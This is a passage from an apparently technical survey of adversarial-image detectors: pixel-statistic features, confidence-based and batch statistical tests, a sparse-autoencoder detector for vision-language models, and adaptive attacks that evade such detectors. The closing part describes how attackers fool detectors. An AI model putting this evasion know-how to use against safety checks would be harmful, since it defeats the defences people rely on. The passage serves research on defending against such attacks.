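The averaging assumes that mirroring or flipping a photograph leaves its statistics much the same. The cut-off in step 3, T = 3, keeps the common differences, which occur often enough to measure even in a fairly small image. Pevný and colleagues found that a wider range didn't help. In their tests with first-order chains, 162 features with T = 4 detected more accurately than 578 features with T = 8, and the second-order set with T = 3 was more accurate than either.

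To see what an attack does to these features, take a row of five pixels from a smooth part of a photograph, with values from 0 to 255:

100, 101, 102, 102, 103

The differences are −1, −1, 0, −1. They form two runs of three, (−1, −1, 0) and (−1, 0, −1), and both are typical of a gentle slope. Now add +2, −2, +2, −2, +2:

102, 99, 104, 100, 105

The differences become 3, −5, 4, −5. Both runs now contain values outside the range from −3 to 3, so the count loses two ordinary runs. With changes half as large, the row would be 101, 100, 103, 101, 104, with differences 1, −3, 2, −3. These runs stay within the range, but their values alternate between positive and negative, which is rare on smooth surfaces. Adding 2 to all five pixels would leave the differences unchanged.

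A single row of pixels is not enough to show that an image is adversarial, because real photographs also contain some odd runs. The detector needs enough runs to tell whether odd ones are more common than in real photographs. A grey image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 221 = 49,504 horizontal runs of four pixels, or about 144 for each of the 343 probabilities. A CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 928, or fewer than three for each.

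Liu and colleagues worked with ImageNet because, they wrote, their method could not do very well on the small images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. The 2021 paper *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* restates the problem as having too few samples of how pixels depend on one another.

### SRM: many predictors at once

SPAM predicts each pixel's value to be that of the pixel next to it. The spatial rich model (SRM) uses 45 different predictors. Some are linear filters like the 3 by 3 grid of Schöttle and colleagues, and others take the smallest or largest of up to five linear residuals. If brightness rises by 80 from a pixel to its right-hand neighbour, because an object ends there, but by only 1 from the same pixel to the one below it, the smaller residual is 1, so the edge doesn't hide a faint change.

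SRM then rounds the residuals to a few levels. With a step q of 2 and a limit T of 2, the levels are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and residuals of 5 and 50 both become 4. Next it counts how often each pattern of four neighbouring levels occurs in the image. Five levels allow 5⁴ = 625 patterns. After merging patterns that mirror each other, the complete set has 34,671 features across all the predictors and several values of q.

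With so many features, even the second half of the detector needs some care. The basic tool is Fisher's linear discriminant, which reduces all the features of an image to one weighted sum. It chooses the weights

w = S⁻¹(μ_adv − μ_clean)

where the μ terms are the average feature vectors of adversarial and clean images and S describes how the features vary together within each group. These weights separate the two averages as far as possible relative to the spread around them. For SRM, S would have about 600 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from tens of thousands of images.

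Liu and colleagues therefore used an ensemble of discriminants, which is standard in steganalysis. Each discriminant trains on a random subset of the features and a random resample of the images, and the discriminants vote on the result. The images left out of a resample provide a running estimate of the error, which the software uses to choose the number of discriminants and the number of features for each. They also expected attackers to have trouble targeting such a detector directly, because it isn't a neural network.

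### Weighting the pixels an attack is likely to change

SPAM and SRM treat every part of an image alike, although an attack may leave much of it almost unchanged. Liu and colleagues borrowed a remedy from steganalysis, making each count reflect how likely its pixels were to have been changed. *Improving Selection-Channel-Aware Steganalysis Features* (2016) describes how this improves detection of some modern hiding methods, which favour certain parts of an image.

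For an adversarial attack, the defender has to estimate these probabilities from the classifier. Against FGSM and IGSM, Liu and colleagues picked 100 target classes at random and computed the gradient of the loss for each one. They took the size of the gradient at every pixel, rescaled it to between 0 and 1, and averaged the 100 maps. An attacker would most want to change the pixels with a high average.

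The enhanced version of SRM changes only the counting. When a pattern of four residuals occurs, SRM adds 1 to its count, and enhanced SRM adds the highest of the four pixels' estimated probabilities. If these are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the pattern counts for 0.9. Enhanced SPAM multiplies the probabilities instead, so the same four pixels would count for only 0.0018. (The published formula for enhanced SPAM applies these pixel weights to a probability for the whole image. The sensible reading is that each run gets its own weight.)

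Plain SPAM and SRM need only the image, which is part of their appeal, but the enhanced versions need the classifier's gradients too. The procedure also depends on the attack. For Carlini and Wagner's attack, the defender runs 100 complete targeted attacks on every incoming image and averages the sizes of the changes. For DeepFool, which can't aim at a target class, the defender makes only one adversarial copy.

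If an incoming image is adversarial, the map describes the altered image. Liu and colleagues reported that an image and its adversarial copy have quite similar maps.

### Results on photographs

Liu and colleagues randomly selected 40,000 ImageNet images and made an untargeted adversarial copy of each, using VGG-16 as the classifier. They trained on 25,000 images, tuned on 5,000 and tested on 10,000. They tested each detector on the same attack they had used to train it. For comparison, they trained SafetyNet, Lu and colleagues' detector, which matches patterns of active units.

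Each cell below gives the share of adversarial images flagged, followed by the share of clean images flagged. Budgets are L-infinity distances on a scale of 0 to 255. The C&W row is for the L2 form of Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ = 0.

| Attack | SPAM | Enhanced SPAM | SRM | Enhanced SRM | SafetyNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 2 | 94.3% / 5.1% | 97.0% / 2.8% | 97.9% / 2.4% | 98.1% / 1.9% | 82.6% / 16.6% |
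| FGSM, ε = 8 | 97.1% / 2.9% | 98.1% / 1.3% | 99.0% / 1.1% | 99.4% / 0.7% | 95.4% / 5.1% |
| IGSM, ε = 2 | 94.1% / 6.0% | 96.4% / 2.9% | 97.0% / 3.3% | 97.2% / 2.9% | 79.8% / 22.5% |
| IGSM, ε = 8 | 96.0% / 3.9% | 97.5% / 2.4% | 98.1% / 2.0% | 98.8% / 1.2% | 93.3% / 6.4% |
| DeepFool | 84.8% / 14.5% | 86.3% / 11.3% | 94.9% / 5.6% | 95.3% / 5.0% | 60.1% / 41.6% |
| C&W | 67.8% / 30.4% | 83.0% / 19.8% | 90.9% / 11.9% | 93.4% / 7.7% | 51.9% / 46.7% |

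A detector using 686 hand-designed features catches 94% of FGSM and IGSM images, although the change of 2 out of 255 is invisible. The simple account of scattered changes predicts this, because both attacks alter pixels across the whole picture, including the smooth parts.

C&W is a much better test. SPAM detects 67.8% of these images but also flags 30.4% of clean ones. Enhanced SRM detects 93.4%, the result that Liu and colleagues emphasised, while SafetyNet does little better than chance. But enhanced SRM still flags 7.7% of clean images, or about one in 13, which is too many for any service to reject from its users.

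C&W is hard to detect partly because it makes smaller changes, but where it makes them seems to matter too. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) measured how closely each attack's changes follow the edges in a picture, using 200 images per attack. Changes from C&W and DeepFool followed the edges more closely, while those from FGSM, PGD and similar attacks looked like noise. Neighbouring pixels already differ at an edge, as in the foliage example. The paper's own detector, which relies on sensitivity to noise rather than SRM, also did worse on C&W and DeepFool.

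Liu and colleagues left neural-network detectors out of their comparison because Carlini and Wagner had found them easy to fool. That is a reasonable way to choose a defence, but the comparison doesn't show whether a network trained on the same 25,000 images would have matched enhanced SRM on these fixed attacks.

In practice, the defender doesn't know which attack is coming. Liu and colleagues proposed running one detector for each common attack. This is much like the separate alarm models of Sperl and colleagues, and false alarms build up in the same way. The enhanced versions would also have to compute a separate probability map for each attack.

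### Fainter attacks

Bonnet and colleagues retested SRM in 2020 and could not reproduce the earlier results. They trained it on 15,651 pairs of clean images and FGSM copies, against EfficientNet-b0, a more recent classifier. They set the threshold so that 5% of clean images exceeded it. SRM detected 72% of FGSM images, 65% of PGD images and 69% of C&W images. A version that also uses colour detected 81% to 84% on the same attacks.

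Bonnet and colleagues suggested two explanations, finer attacks and rounding, and their figures make the first very plausible. They increased the FGSM change only until the label flipped, instead of using a fixed budget. With pixel values from 0 to 255, the average L2 distance was 286, whereas FGSM with a budget of 2 would give about 776 on images of that size. Their PGD images had an average distance of 84, about what one would get by changing 7,000 of an image's 150,528 values by one step each. Detecting 65% of such images is still quite good, but it is far below 97%.

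Rounding could matter for DeepFool and C&W, which produce fractional pixel values. If Liu and colleagues didn't round them, their detectors may have learned partly to recognise fractions, which an image file could not have contained. This can't explain the gap for FGSM, since adding 2 to or subtracting 2 from a whole number gives another whole number.

The detector did nearly as well on C&W as on FGSM, even though it had trained only on FGSM. The choice of training attack therefore seems to have mattered little in this trial, though it is another possible cause of the drop for C&W.

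Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space*, found a similar weakness. They tested SRM on several newer attacks designed to make very small or very few changes, using a separate detector for each attack. SRM's accuracy was 99.7% on PGD with a budget of 0.03 (pixels from 0 to 1), 87.2% on C&W, and only 65.6% on DDN, which searches efficiently for a small L2 change.

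DDN had been the easiest attack for SRM to detect in the trial by Bonnet and colleagues, where SRM caught 80% of its images. Their DDN images had an average L2 distance of 186, about twice that of their C&W images. Knowing which attack was used is therefore little help in judging how hard it is to detect, unless the size of the change is also known.

### Joining pixel statistics to other evidence

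If an attack's changes are too faint to detect from the pixels alone, a detector can also use the classifier's confidence. Lu and colleagues had already used low confidence to catch attacks that stop as soon as the label flips. Chen and colleagues found more generally that the larger an attack's changes, the more confident the classifier tends to be in the wrong label, so attacks with faint changes tend to produce lower confidence.

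Their detector, PACA (for "pixel artifacts and confidence artifacts"), has two networks of the same design. One reads the image. The other reads a map that the detector computes from the classifier in three steps:

1. Run the classifier and take the probability p of its preferred label.
2. Compute the loss −log p, which is larger when the classifier is less sure.
3. Find the gradient of this loss at every pixel and take its absolute value.

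PACA adds the scores from the two networks. The image network avoids average pooling in its early layers because averaging adjacent pixels would smooth away the small differences that the detector needs.

Chen and colleagues tested on ImageNet, with ResNet34 as the classifier, and on Caltech-256 (photographs of 256 kinds of object), with VGG16. They kept only the attacks that had fooled the classifier. The figures are overall accuracies, without separate false positive rates. The EAD attack favours sparse changes, and SF is evidently SparseFool, which alters only a few pixels.

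| Attack | SRM, ImageNet | PACA, ImageNet | SRM, Caltech-256 | PACA, Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| C&W | 87.2% | 96.1% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| EAD | 74.8% | 89.2% | 83.5% | 90.7% |
| DDN | 65.6% | 91.5% | 78.1% | 97.3% |
| SF | 53.4% | 98.3% | 82.8% | 97.2% |

They then removed one network at a time, still on ImageNet. Without the image network, accuracy on DDN barely changed, from 91.5% to 91.1%, while accuracy on C&W fell from 96.1% to 68.5%. Without the gradient network, accuracy fell to 76.2% on DDN and only to 92.2% on C&W. This is good evidence that the two networks detect different things. It also means the best results on very faint attacks come mostly from the classifier's behaviour rather than from the pixels.

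In *Adversarial Example Detection Bayesian Game*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues paired SRM with a stability test, which adds noise to the image, removes it and checks whether the label has changed. As C&W's confidence setting κ increased, SRM became better at detecting the attack and the stability test became worse. They ran the stability test first and then used SRM on the images that passed.

They also let the attacker choose κ with this arrangement in mind and let the defender divide the allowed false positives between the two tests. Each side then settled on its best mixture of choices. With 3% false positives in total, the two tests together caught 36% of targeted C&W images, but only 20% when the defender knew only that the attack was one of four. These attackers adjusted only one setting and never used the detector's gradients, yet a moderate κ was enough to weaken both tests.

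*Detecting adversarial examples by additional evidence from noise domain* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2021) first measures total variation, the sum of the differences between adjacent pixels. On ImageNet it averaged 13,390 for clean images, 14,465 after IGSM and 16,189 after FGSM. The paper's detector uses three of SRM's filters but not its pattern counts. The filters turn the image into a map of residuals. One convolutional network processes this map, another processes the ordinary colour image, and a final network combines their outputs.

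They trained on PGD alone, with a budget of 8/255 (pixel values from 0 to 1), and tested on five attacks. On ten ImageNet classes with VGG16 as the classifier, the combined detector flagged at least 99.4% of the images from four of the attacks and 94.4% of those from IGSM. When they trained it on IGSM instead, it flagged at most 70% of the images from any attack, including IGSM itself.

Although the detector does not use the classifier, its detection rate fell to 70.7% for FGSM and 50.7% for IGSM when the attacks targeted InceptionNetV3. For PGD, the rate was mostly similar across the targeted classifiers.

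The clearest evidence for the residual map comes from fainter attacks. The detectors were still trained at 8/255, but the PGD budget in the test was reduced to 2/255. The colour network caught 31.0% of these images and the residual network caught 88.8%. The combination caught 70.2%, so adding the colour image to the residual map made detection worse at this budget.

Gao and colleagues reported no false positive rates, but their other figures imply a minimum. An ROC curve never falls from left to right, so the area under it is at least the true positive rate multiplied by one minus the false positive rate. For the residual network at 2/255, the area is 0.826 and the true positive rate is 0.888, so it must have flagged at least 7% of clean images, and possibly many more.

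In this trial, the residual network alone detected between 86% and 99% of the adversarial images on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack, when the attacks targeted the classifier used in training. As remarked earlier, a 32 by 32 image may have too few pixels to fill a table of several hundred probabilities, but this network takes the residual map directly as input and doesn't need such a table. However, the colour network also did very well on CIFAR-10, so these results are weak evidence that pixel statistics add much on small images.

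### Detectors since 2025

Few detectors from 2025 or 2026 rely mainly on statistics of neighbouring pixels, and those few no longer use SPAM or the full SRM. SRM still detects hidden messages well. In *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (2026), it was right more than 99% of the time for every hiding method but one. But steganalysis has largely switched to neural networks such as SRNet, as *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025) describes.

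The most closely related recent work is *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reduces each image to 51 numbers. Thirty-nine describe the strength and direction of local brightness changes, and nine describe how the image divides between coarse and fine detail. Two more measure edges and texture, and the last measures how far the image lies from a reference set of clean ones. Small conventional classifiers then use these numbers to decide whether the image is adversarial. With 3,000 clean and 3,000 adversarial images per attack, they were right at least 97.8% of the time on attacks they had been trained on.

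On unfamiliar attacks, accuracy ranged from 86.2% to 99.6%. The lowest figure came from a small network trained on C&W and tested on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet pictures. Its AUC was 99.2%, so its scores still separated clean images from adversarial ones almost perfectly, but the threshold was wrong for the new attack. A service could correct this only by using examples of that attack or by setting the threshold on clean images alone, as Schöttle and colleagues did.

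Yang and colleagues also offered a proof that clean and adversarial images are linearly separable in these features, but it gives little support for a detector. It uses the difference between one image and its adversarial copy to construct a line dividing them, and such a line exists for any two distinct points. A detector needs a single boundary that works for all images, and the evidence for that comes from the trials.

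*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) returns to a single statistic that needs no training. The statistic is an image's gradient energy, roughly the sum of the squared brightness changes from pixel to pixel, computed with more accurate derivative formulas than simple subtraction. Corbino tested it on one standard picture of peppers, with an attack budget of 16/255 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. FGSM raised the statistic to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value, and PGD raised it to about twice that value. A smooth change with the same amplitude as the attacks moved it by less than 1%. Any detection threshold would depend on how much clean photographs vary on this measure, which a single picture can't show.

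## Experiments on what the detectors respond to

Detectors with high detection rates on known attacks could be responding to something that all adversarial images share, to the way one attack alters pixels, to a quirk of the dataset, or to signs that a program has modified the file. To tell these apart, researchers change one condition, such as the attack, the dataset or the classifier, and check whether detection still works.

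### Changing the strength or type of attack

Gong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 detector on adversarial images with a perturbation budget of 0.03 (L-infinity, pixels from 0 to 1). It was nearly perfect at that budget and flagged every FGSM image at 0.1 and 0.3, but it flagged only 0.30% at 0.01, a budget that still lets a pixel change by more than two levels on the 0–255 scale. In effect, the detector had learned to treat perturbations below some minimum strength as clean. Results on MNIST and SVHN were similar.

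Changing the attack had much the same effect. A detector trained on FGSM did badly on JSMA, which changes one pixel at a time, and vice versa. When Gong and colleagues trained a detector on a mixture of the two, it was over 99% accurate on both. They compared the poor transfer between attacks to training a classifier on CIFAR-10 and testing it on house numbers, since one network can learn both tasks but doesn't learn one from training on the other.

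Metzen and colleagues likewise found that detectors trained on faint changes usually caught larger ones, but not the reverse. They also tested each detector on attacks it hadn't seen. The table gives some of the detectors' accuracies on ten ImageNet classes, where guessing would score 50%. The L-infinity version of DeepFool minimises the largest change to any pixel instead of the L2 distance.

| Attack in the test | Trained on FGSM | Trained on iterative L2 | Trained on DeepFool L-infinity |
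|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 63% | 89% |
| Basic iterative method | 84% | 61% | 89% |
| Iterative L2 | 66% | 90% | 87% |
| DeepFool L2 | 61% | 78% | 81% |
| DeepFool L-infinity | 80% | 69% | 91% |

The test used only 500 images and their adversarial copies, so differences of two or three points mean little, but the larger gaps are clear enough. The detector trained on FGSM performs close to chance on DeepFool L2, while the one trained on DeepFool L-infinity does well on every attack tested.

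It would be convenient if training on DeepFool solved the problem, but on CIFAR-10 it didn't. There, detectors trained on DeepFool generalised poorly to other attacks, and those trained on the iterative attacks generalised fairly well to DeepFool. (The DeepFool detectors on CIFAR-10 also read a later layer of the classifier, which may be part of the reason.)

Metzen and colleagues offered an explanation that fits both results. Many different changes to any given image would fool the classifier, and each attack produces one of them. If an attack's changes share a pattern, a detector can learn it, but the detector generalises to another attack only if that attack's changes follow a similar pattern. On this view, what the detector learns depends partly on how the attack searches for a change. They suggested developing an attack that selects changes more randomly, which would be harder to detect.

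### Changing the image collection

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) tests a detector for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. An attack on such a model alters an image so that the model describes something else. The detector, called SAEgis, works in four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on one layer of the model. This is a network that re-expresses the layer's activations in terms of 32,768 features, only 64 of which it keeps at any position in the image, and then tries to reconstruct the original activations from them.
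2. Run 800 clean and 100 adversarial images through the model. Score each feature on each image by its peak activation times log(1 + the number of positions where it is active), and keep the 256 features whose average score is most raised by the attack.
3. For a new image, count how many of these 256 features are active at each position, and average the counts.
4. Set the threshold so that 2% of held-out clean images exceed it.

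The autoencoder never trains on adversarial images. They are needed only to choose the features, and in one test ten were enough for fairly good detection.

The paper uses three image collections: NIPS17, from a 2017 attack competition; LLaVA, a set of general pictures; and a medical set. It reports recall, the share of adversarial images flagged, and precision, the share of flagged images that are adversarial. Each test had 100 clean and 100 adversarial images, so the number of false alarms can be calculated from these two figures. For example, if a detector flags all 100 adversarial images and its precision is 81.9%, it flagged 122 images in total, 22 of them clean.

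The next table applies this to FOA-Attack, one of the two stronger attacks in the paper. Each cell gives the adversarial images flagged, then the clean images flagged. SAEgis combines three layers here. The other method uses the ordinary activations of the same layers and checks whether an image's activations are closer to the clean average or the adversarial average.

| Features and threshold from | Tested on | SAEgis | Ordinary activations |
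|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 | NIPS17 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 2 |
| LLaVA | LLaVA | 99 / 2 | 100 / 7 |
| Medical | Medical | 92 / 5 | 95 / 1 |
| NIPS17 | Medical | 92 / 1 | 100 / 4 |
| LLaVA | Medical | 93 / 2 | 100 / 43 |
| Medical | NIPS17 | 100 / 22 | 100 / 78 |
| Medical | LLaVA | 99 / 16 | 100 / 96 |

In the last row, the rival detector flags almost every picture. It also catches every attack, so its detection rate alone would look perfect. SAEgis does far better, but when it moves from medical images to ordinary ones, a threshold meant to give 2% false alarms gives 22%. The 2% figure is itself imprecise because it depends on the two highest-scoring images out of 100.

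Some of these failures should be easy to repair. In one case, clean images from the new collection activated more of the chosen features, so the threshold was too low. A service could raise it using its own clean images, without generating new attacks. In another case, when the attack changed, the clean and adversarial scores overlapped so much that no threshold would have worked.

That second failure came from a late layer, where the model's vision component passes its output to the language component. With features chosen on an older attack, SSA-CWA, this layer caught 35% of M-Attack images on NIPS17, compared with 95% when the features were chosen on M-Attack. The first layer of the vision component caught 91%, and all three layers together caught 99%. Early layers respond to edges and fine texture, and many of the features chosen there were the same for every attack. The overlap between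 the features chosen for SSA-CWA and those chosen for the newer attacks was smaller in deeper layers.

This is some evidence for a low-level trace common to several attacks. But the early features of M-Attack and FOA-Attack overlap almost completely, so the two cross-attack tests are closer to one test than to two independent ones. The paper also tested the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a general measure of how unusual an image is. This error barely differed between clean and adversarial images, which counts against the idea that adversarial images are unusual for the model overall.

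### Changing the classifier

A detector that reads a classifier's activations may stop working when the owner replaces the classifier, because another network produces different activations for the same image. In *GraphRectify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) tried to move a detector from one network to another. They replaced ResNet18 with ResNet34, ResNet34 with ResNet18, and ResNet18 with MobileNetV2, which has a quite different design. They used 32-by-32-pixel images from CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10 (another set of object photographs).

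Their original detector condenses the activations at four stages of the network into four vectors of 128 numbers. A small graph network then looks at how similar these vectors are to one another and produces a score. After the replacement, the graph network stays frozen. GraphRectify learns a new way to condense the activations, and adds a small correction to each vector:

corrected vector = new vector + 0.1 · tanh(R(new vector, old vector))

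R is a small trained network, and tanh keeps every entry of the correction between −0.1 and 0.1. The old vector comes from running the old classifier on the same image.

The attacks changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, and targeted the classifier and detector together. Averaged over all conditions, the AUC was 0.299 when Vashagh and Razavi-Far reused the detector without adaptation, 0.840 when they trained a new one on the new network, and 0.877 with GraphRectify. With only 1% of the training data, the AUC was 0.789 for a new detector and 0.764 for GraphRectify.

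An AUC of 0.299 is worse than guessing, probably because the detector's scores are no longer very informative on the new network and the attack lowers them for adversarial images. Such an attack would bring the AUC below 0.5 even if the scores were uninformative. The detector was barely reused on MobileNetV2, where the AUC was 0.141, because the layer sizes don't match and part of the detector had to start from random values.

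The gain from 0.840 to 0.877 is also weaker evidence than it seems that detectors learn something general. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far replaced the old vectors with zeros, the AUC fell to 0.819, below that of a new detector. So the frozen graph network helped only when the old classifier was still running alongside the new one, and the gain may come from having a second network process the image. GraphRectify also blocks gradients through the old classifier. If the attacks were computed with those gradients blocked, they were weaker against GraphRectify than against a new detector.

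### The border pixels of MNIST

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions in which a set of images varies and orders them from most to least variation. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so PCA produces 784 components, and any image is a weighted sum of them. The first components capture broad differences in shape, and the last ones capture patterns that rarely occur. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial images put more weight on the late components than clean images do.

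This sounds like a general property, since nothing restricts an attack to the patterns that are common in real images. Carlini and Wagner reproduced the result on MNIST by averaging the absolute weight on each component over many images. The averages for real and adversarial images differed greatly on the late components but not on the early ones.

They then looked for the cause. The makers of MNIST centred each digit on a larger grid, so the pixels at the border are almost always exactly zero. A pixel that never changes contributes no variance, so PCA puts it in the last components. The last 74 together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images. An attack that raises a border pixel even slightly, from 0 to 0.001, therefore produces a huge relative increase in those components.

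The detector responded mostly to whether the border was still black. A program that checked the corner pixels could do much the same, and an attacker could evade the detector by leaving the border unchanged. Carlini and Wagner repeated the measurement on CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the whole frame, and found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images.

Another detector they tested, which measures how typical an image's late-layer activations are for its class, also worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial images looked more typical than the originals. A good result on MNIST alone is therefore weak evidence, and this applies to pixel statistics too. For example, the linear predictor of Schöttle and colleagues could use MNIST's black background.

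### Testing a whole set of images

Differences that are too faint to see in one image may still show up across many. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test compares a set X of clean reference images with a set Y of incoming ones and asks whether both could come from the same distribution. It needs a kernel, a function k(a, b) that measures how similar two images are. A common choice gives 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. The statistic is

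MMD² = average k within X + average k within Y − 2 × average k between X and Y

Suppose pairs of clean images have an average similarity of 0.60, and so do pairs of incoming images. The statistic is 0 if the average similarity between a clean image and an incoming one is also 0.60, and 0.10 if it is 0.55.

Some difference will arise by chance, so the test also needs a threshold. A permutation test pools the two sets, shuffles them, splits them again at random and recomputes the statistic. After 99 shuffles there are 100 values, including the original, and the test raises an alarm if the original value is among the top five. If all the incoming images are clean and come from the same source as the reference set, the original split is equivalent to a random one, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, whatever kernel the defender uses.

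Grosse and colleagues used this test to detect batches of 50 FGSM images on MNIST. When Carlini and Wagner repeated it with their own attack, which makes much smaller changes, it detected nothing in sets of 100 images on MNIST, or even with all 10,000 test images on CIFAR-10. They argued that if one of the most powerful tests of this kind couldn't find a difference, statistical tests would need significant modification to be useful.

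The result is less surprising given how small the changes were. On one CIFAR-10 network, their attack moved images by an average L2 distance of about 0.17, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Two unrelated CIFAR-10 images are roughly 20 apart, assuming a typical standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel value. A shift of less than 1% of that distance will hardly change the value of a kernel that compares raw pixels.

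The later reply, SAMMD, by Gao and co-workers (not the group that used SRM's filters), kept the test but changed the kernel. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as applying MMD to the activations of the classifier's second-to-last layer. An attack has to move an image a long way in that space to change its label, so a kernel defined there has a much larger difference to measure. In *USAD*'s trials on CIFAR-10, with false alarms held to about 5%, SAMMD detected 83% of batches of 50 PGD images and 29% of batches of ten. The attacks had a budget of 4/255 (L-infinity, pixels from 0 to 1).

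Carlini and Wagner found only that one kernel couldn't distinguish the two distributions for one attack, which doesn't show that the distributions were the same. SAMMD's result isn't a direct repeat of their experiment, because PGD at 4/255 changes images much more than their attack did.

### USAD: spread and instability

With few images, MMD is mainly sensitive to a shift in the average. Zhou and colleagues argued that attacks also change how widely the activations spread and how much they fluctuate when someone adds noise to the image. USAD, short for uncertainty-aware statistical adversarial detection, measures both.

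USAD measures the spread of a set as one minus the average kernel similarity between the activations of different images. If that similarity is 0.60 in the clean set and 0.45 in the incoming one, the spreads are 0.40 and 0.55, and the statistic is the squared difference, 0.0225. For the fluctuation, USAD makes 200 noisy copies of each image and records how the activations vary together across the copies. It then applies an MMD test to these records instead of the images. USAD uses a permutation test on a weighted combination of the two statistics to decide whether to raise an alarm.

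On the same PGD attack, USAD detected essentially every batch of ten, while the best competing MMD-based method detected 75%. These batches contained only adversarial images, which makes detection easier. Zhou and colleagues also tested a mix of clean and adversarial images, using 100 reference images and a PGD budget of 8/255.

| Adversarial share of the batch | Alarm rate, 50 images | Alarm rate, 1,000 images |
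|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 11.1% |
| 1% | (no adversarial image) | 6.7% |

When 1% of the images are adversarial, USAD raises an alarm barely more often than its false alarm rate. Zhou and colleagues explain this with a rough formula in which the evidence grows with the effective sample size multiplied by the square of the adversarial share. The effective sample size is nm/(n + m) for n reference images and m incoming ones. Halving the share therefore requires about four times the effective sample. With 100 reference images, the effective sample is 33 for a batch of 50 and 91 for a batch of 1,000, and can never exceed 100, so the reference set has to grow as well. At 100 attacks per million images, as in the earlier service example, the share is a thousandth of 10%, and the test would need about a million times the effective sample it needs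 at 10%.

When PGD was adapted to also reduce the difference in spread, USAD's spread statistic alone detected only 19% of batches of ten, down from 100%. Ordinary PGD evidently produces the unusual spread but doesn't need it. The fluctuation statistic was harder to suppress, with its detection rate falling from 49% to 39%, and full USAD still detected 82% of batches when the attack targeted both statistics. However, USAD detected only 45% of batches of 50 against an adaptive version of Carlini and Wagner's attack.

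Both statistics also respond to clean images from a new source. Zhou and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean pictures for the same ten classes. At a threshold meant for 5% false alarms, the fluctuation statistic flagged 7.8% of these batches and the spread statistic flagged 9.8%. When the thresholds were raised so that only 1% of the new clean batches were flagged, both statistics still caught more than 99% of the batches made up entirely of PGD images. A defender can therefore handle a mild change of source when examples from the new source are available and every image in the attacked batch is adversarial.

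### File formats and cameras

Steganalysts have long known that a detector trained on photographs from one source can make many more errors on photographs from another. They call this cover-source mismatch, where the "cover" is the image before anyone hides a message in it. SPAM and SRM measure how neighbouring pixels depend on one another, and sensors, noise reduction, resizing and compression all affect that dependence. The same problem should arise for detectors of adversarial images, and simple calculations show how large the effects could be.

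In the earlier example, changing pixels by +2 or −2 (on a scale of 0 to 255) added 8 to the variance of the difference between neighbours. This calculation does not depend on whether the changes fool a classifier, so sensor noise with a standard deviation of 2 would add the same amount if it were independent from pixel to pixel. Camera processing makes the noise partly dependent, which reduces the effect, but a clean photograph taken in poor light could still look much like an attacked one by this measure.

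Resizing has the opposite effect. Suppose the sky in that example brightens by 1 per pixel, so that the attack raises the average squared difference from 1 to 9. If the picture is halved in width and height by averaging each block of four pixels, the attack's changes partly cancel and add only 2 instead of 8. Neighbouring pixels in the smaller picture show points twice as far apart, so their clean squared difference is 4. The attack raises it from 4 to 6, which is much harder to detect.

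JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, most coarsely for the finest ones. Suppose an attack adds a checkerboard of +2 and −2 to a flat grey block. The strongest pattern this creates has a strength of about 13. At quality 75, the usual table rounds that strength to the nearest multiple of 50, so the pattern disappears along with all the weaker ones, and the block is flat again. At quality 90, where compression is milder, the step is 20, so 13 rounds up to 20 and this part of the attack's trace becomes stronger.

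Compression that removes an attack's pixel trace may also stop the attack from working. Gong and colleagues cite experiments by Kurakin and colleagues in which JPEG compression, blurring and similar operations could restore the correct label for over 80% of adversarial images. They also report that this worked poorly on low-resolution images such as MNIST. The danger for a detector is an attack that still works after compression has removed its pixel trace.

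The way image files were processed can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. ImageNet pictures are JPEG files, and researchers normally decode and resize them before running the attack. The clean images then keep the pixel statistics this processing produces, while the attack alters them in the adversarial copies. A detector could score well by responding to any such alteration, and it would then also flag harmless edits such as sharpening or added film grain. A useful control would be to add random noise to clean images, matched in size to the adversarial changes, apply the same resizing and compression to all the images, and count how many of the noisy ones the detector flags.

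## Tests by attackers who know the detector: trained detectors

An adaptive attack searches for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector. Anyone can verify a success by running the image through both networks. When the attack fails, either no such image exists within the perturbation budget or the search missed it, so a low success rate is evidence of robustness only if the search was strong.

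Defenders' own tests often miss attacks that would defeat their systems. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues selected thirteen defences from recent machine-learning conferences and got past all of them using only well-known tools. Almost all of the defenders had already run adaptive attacks on their own systems, which hardly anyone did in 2017, but many had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

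### Treating "adversarial" as one more class

The detector of Grosse and colleagues is the simplest to attack directly, because it is a digit classifier with an eleventh output for "adversarial". An ordinary targeted attack that makes this network output a chosen wrong digit also evades detection, since the output is not the eleventh class.

For detectors that are separate networks, Carlini and Wagner built the extra class themselves. They kept the classifier's raw scores Z₁ to Z_N for its N classes and added one more:

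Z_adv = (D + 1) × (largest of Z₁ to Z_N)

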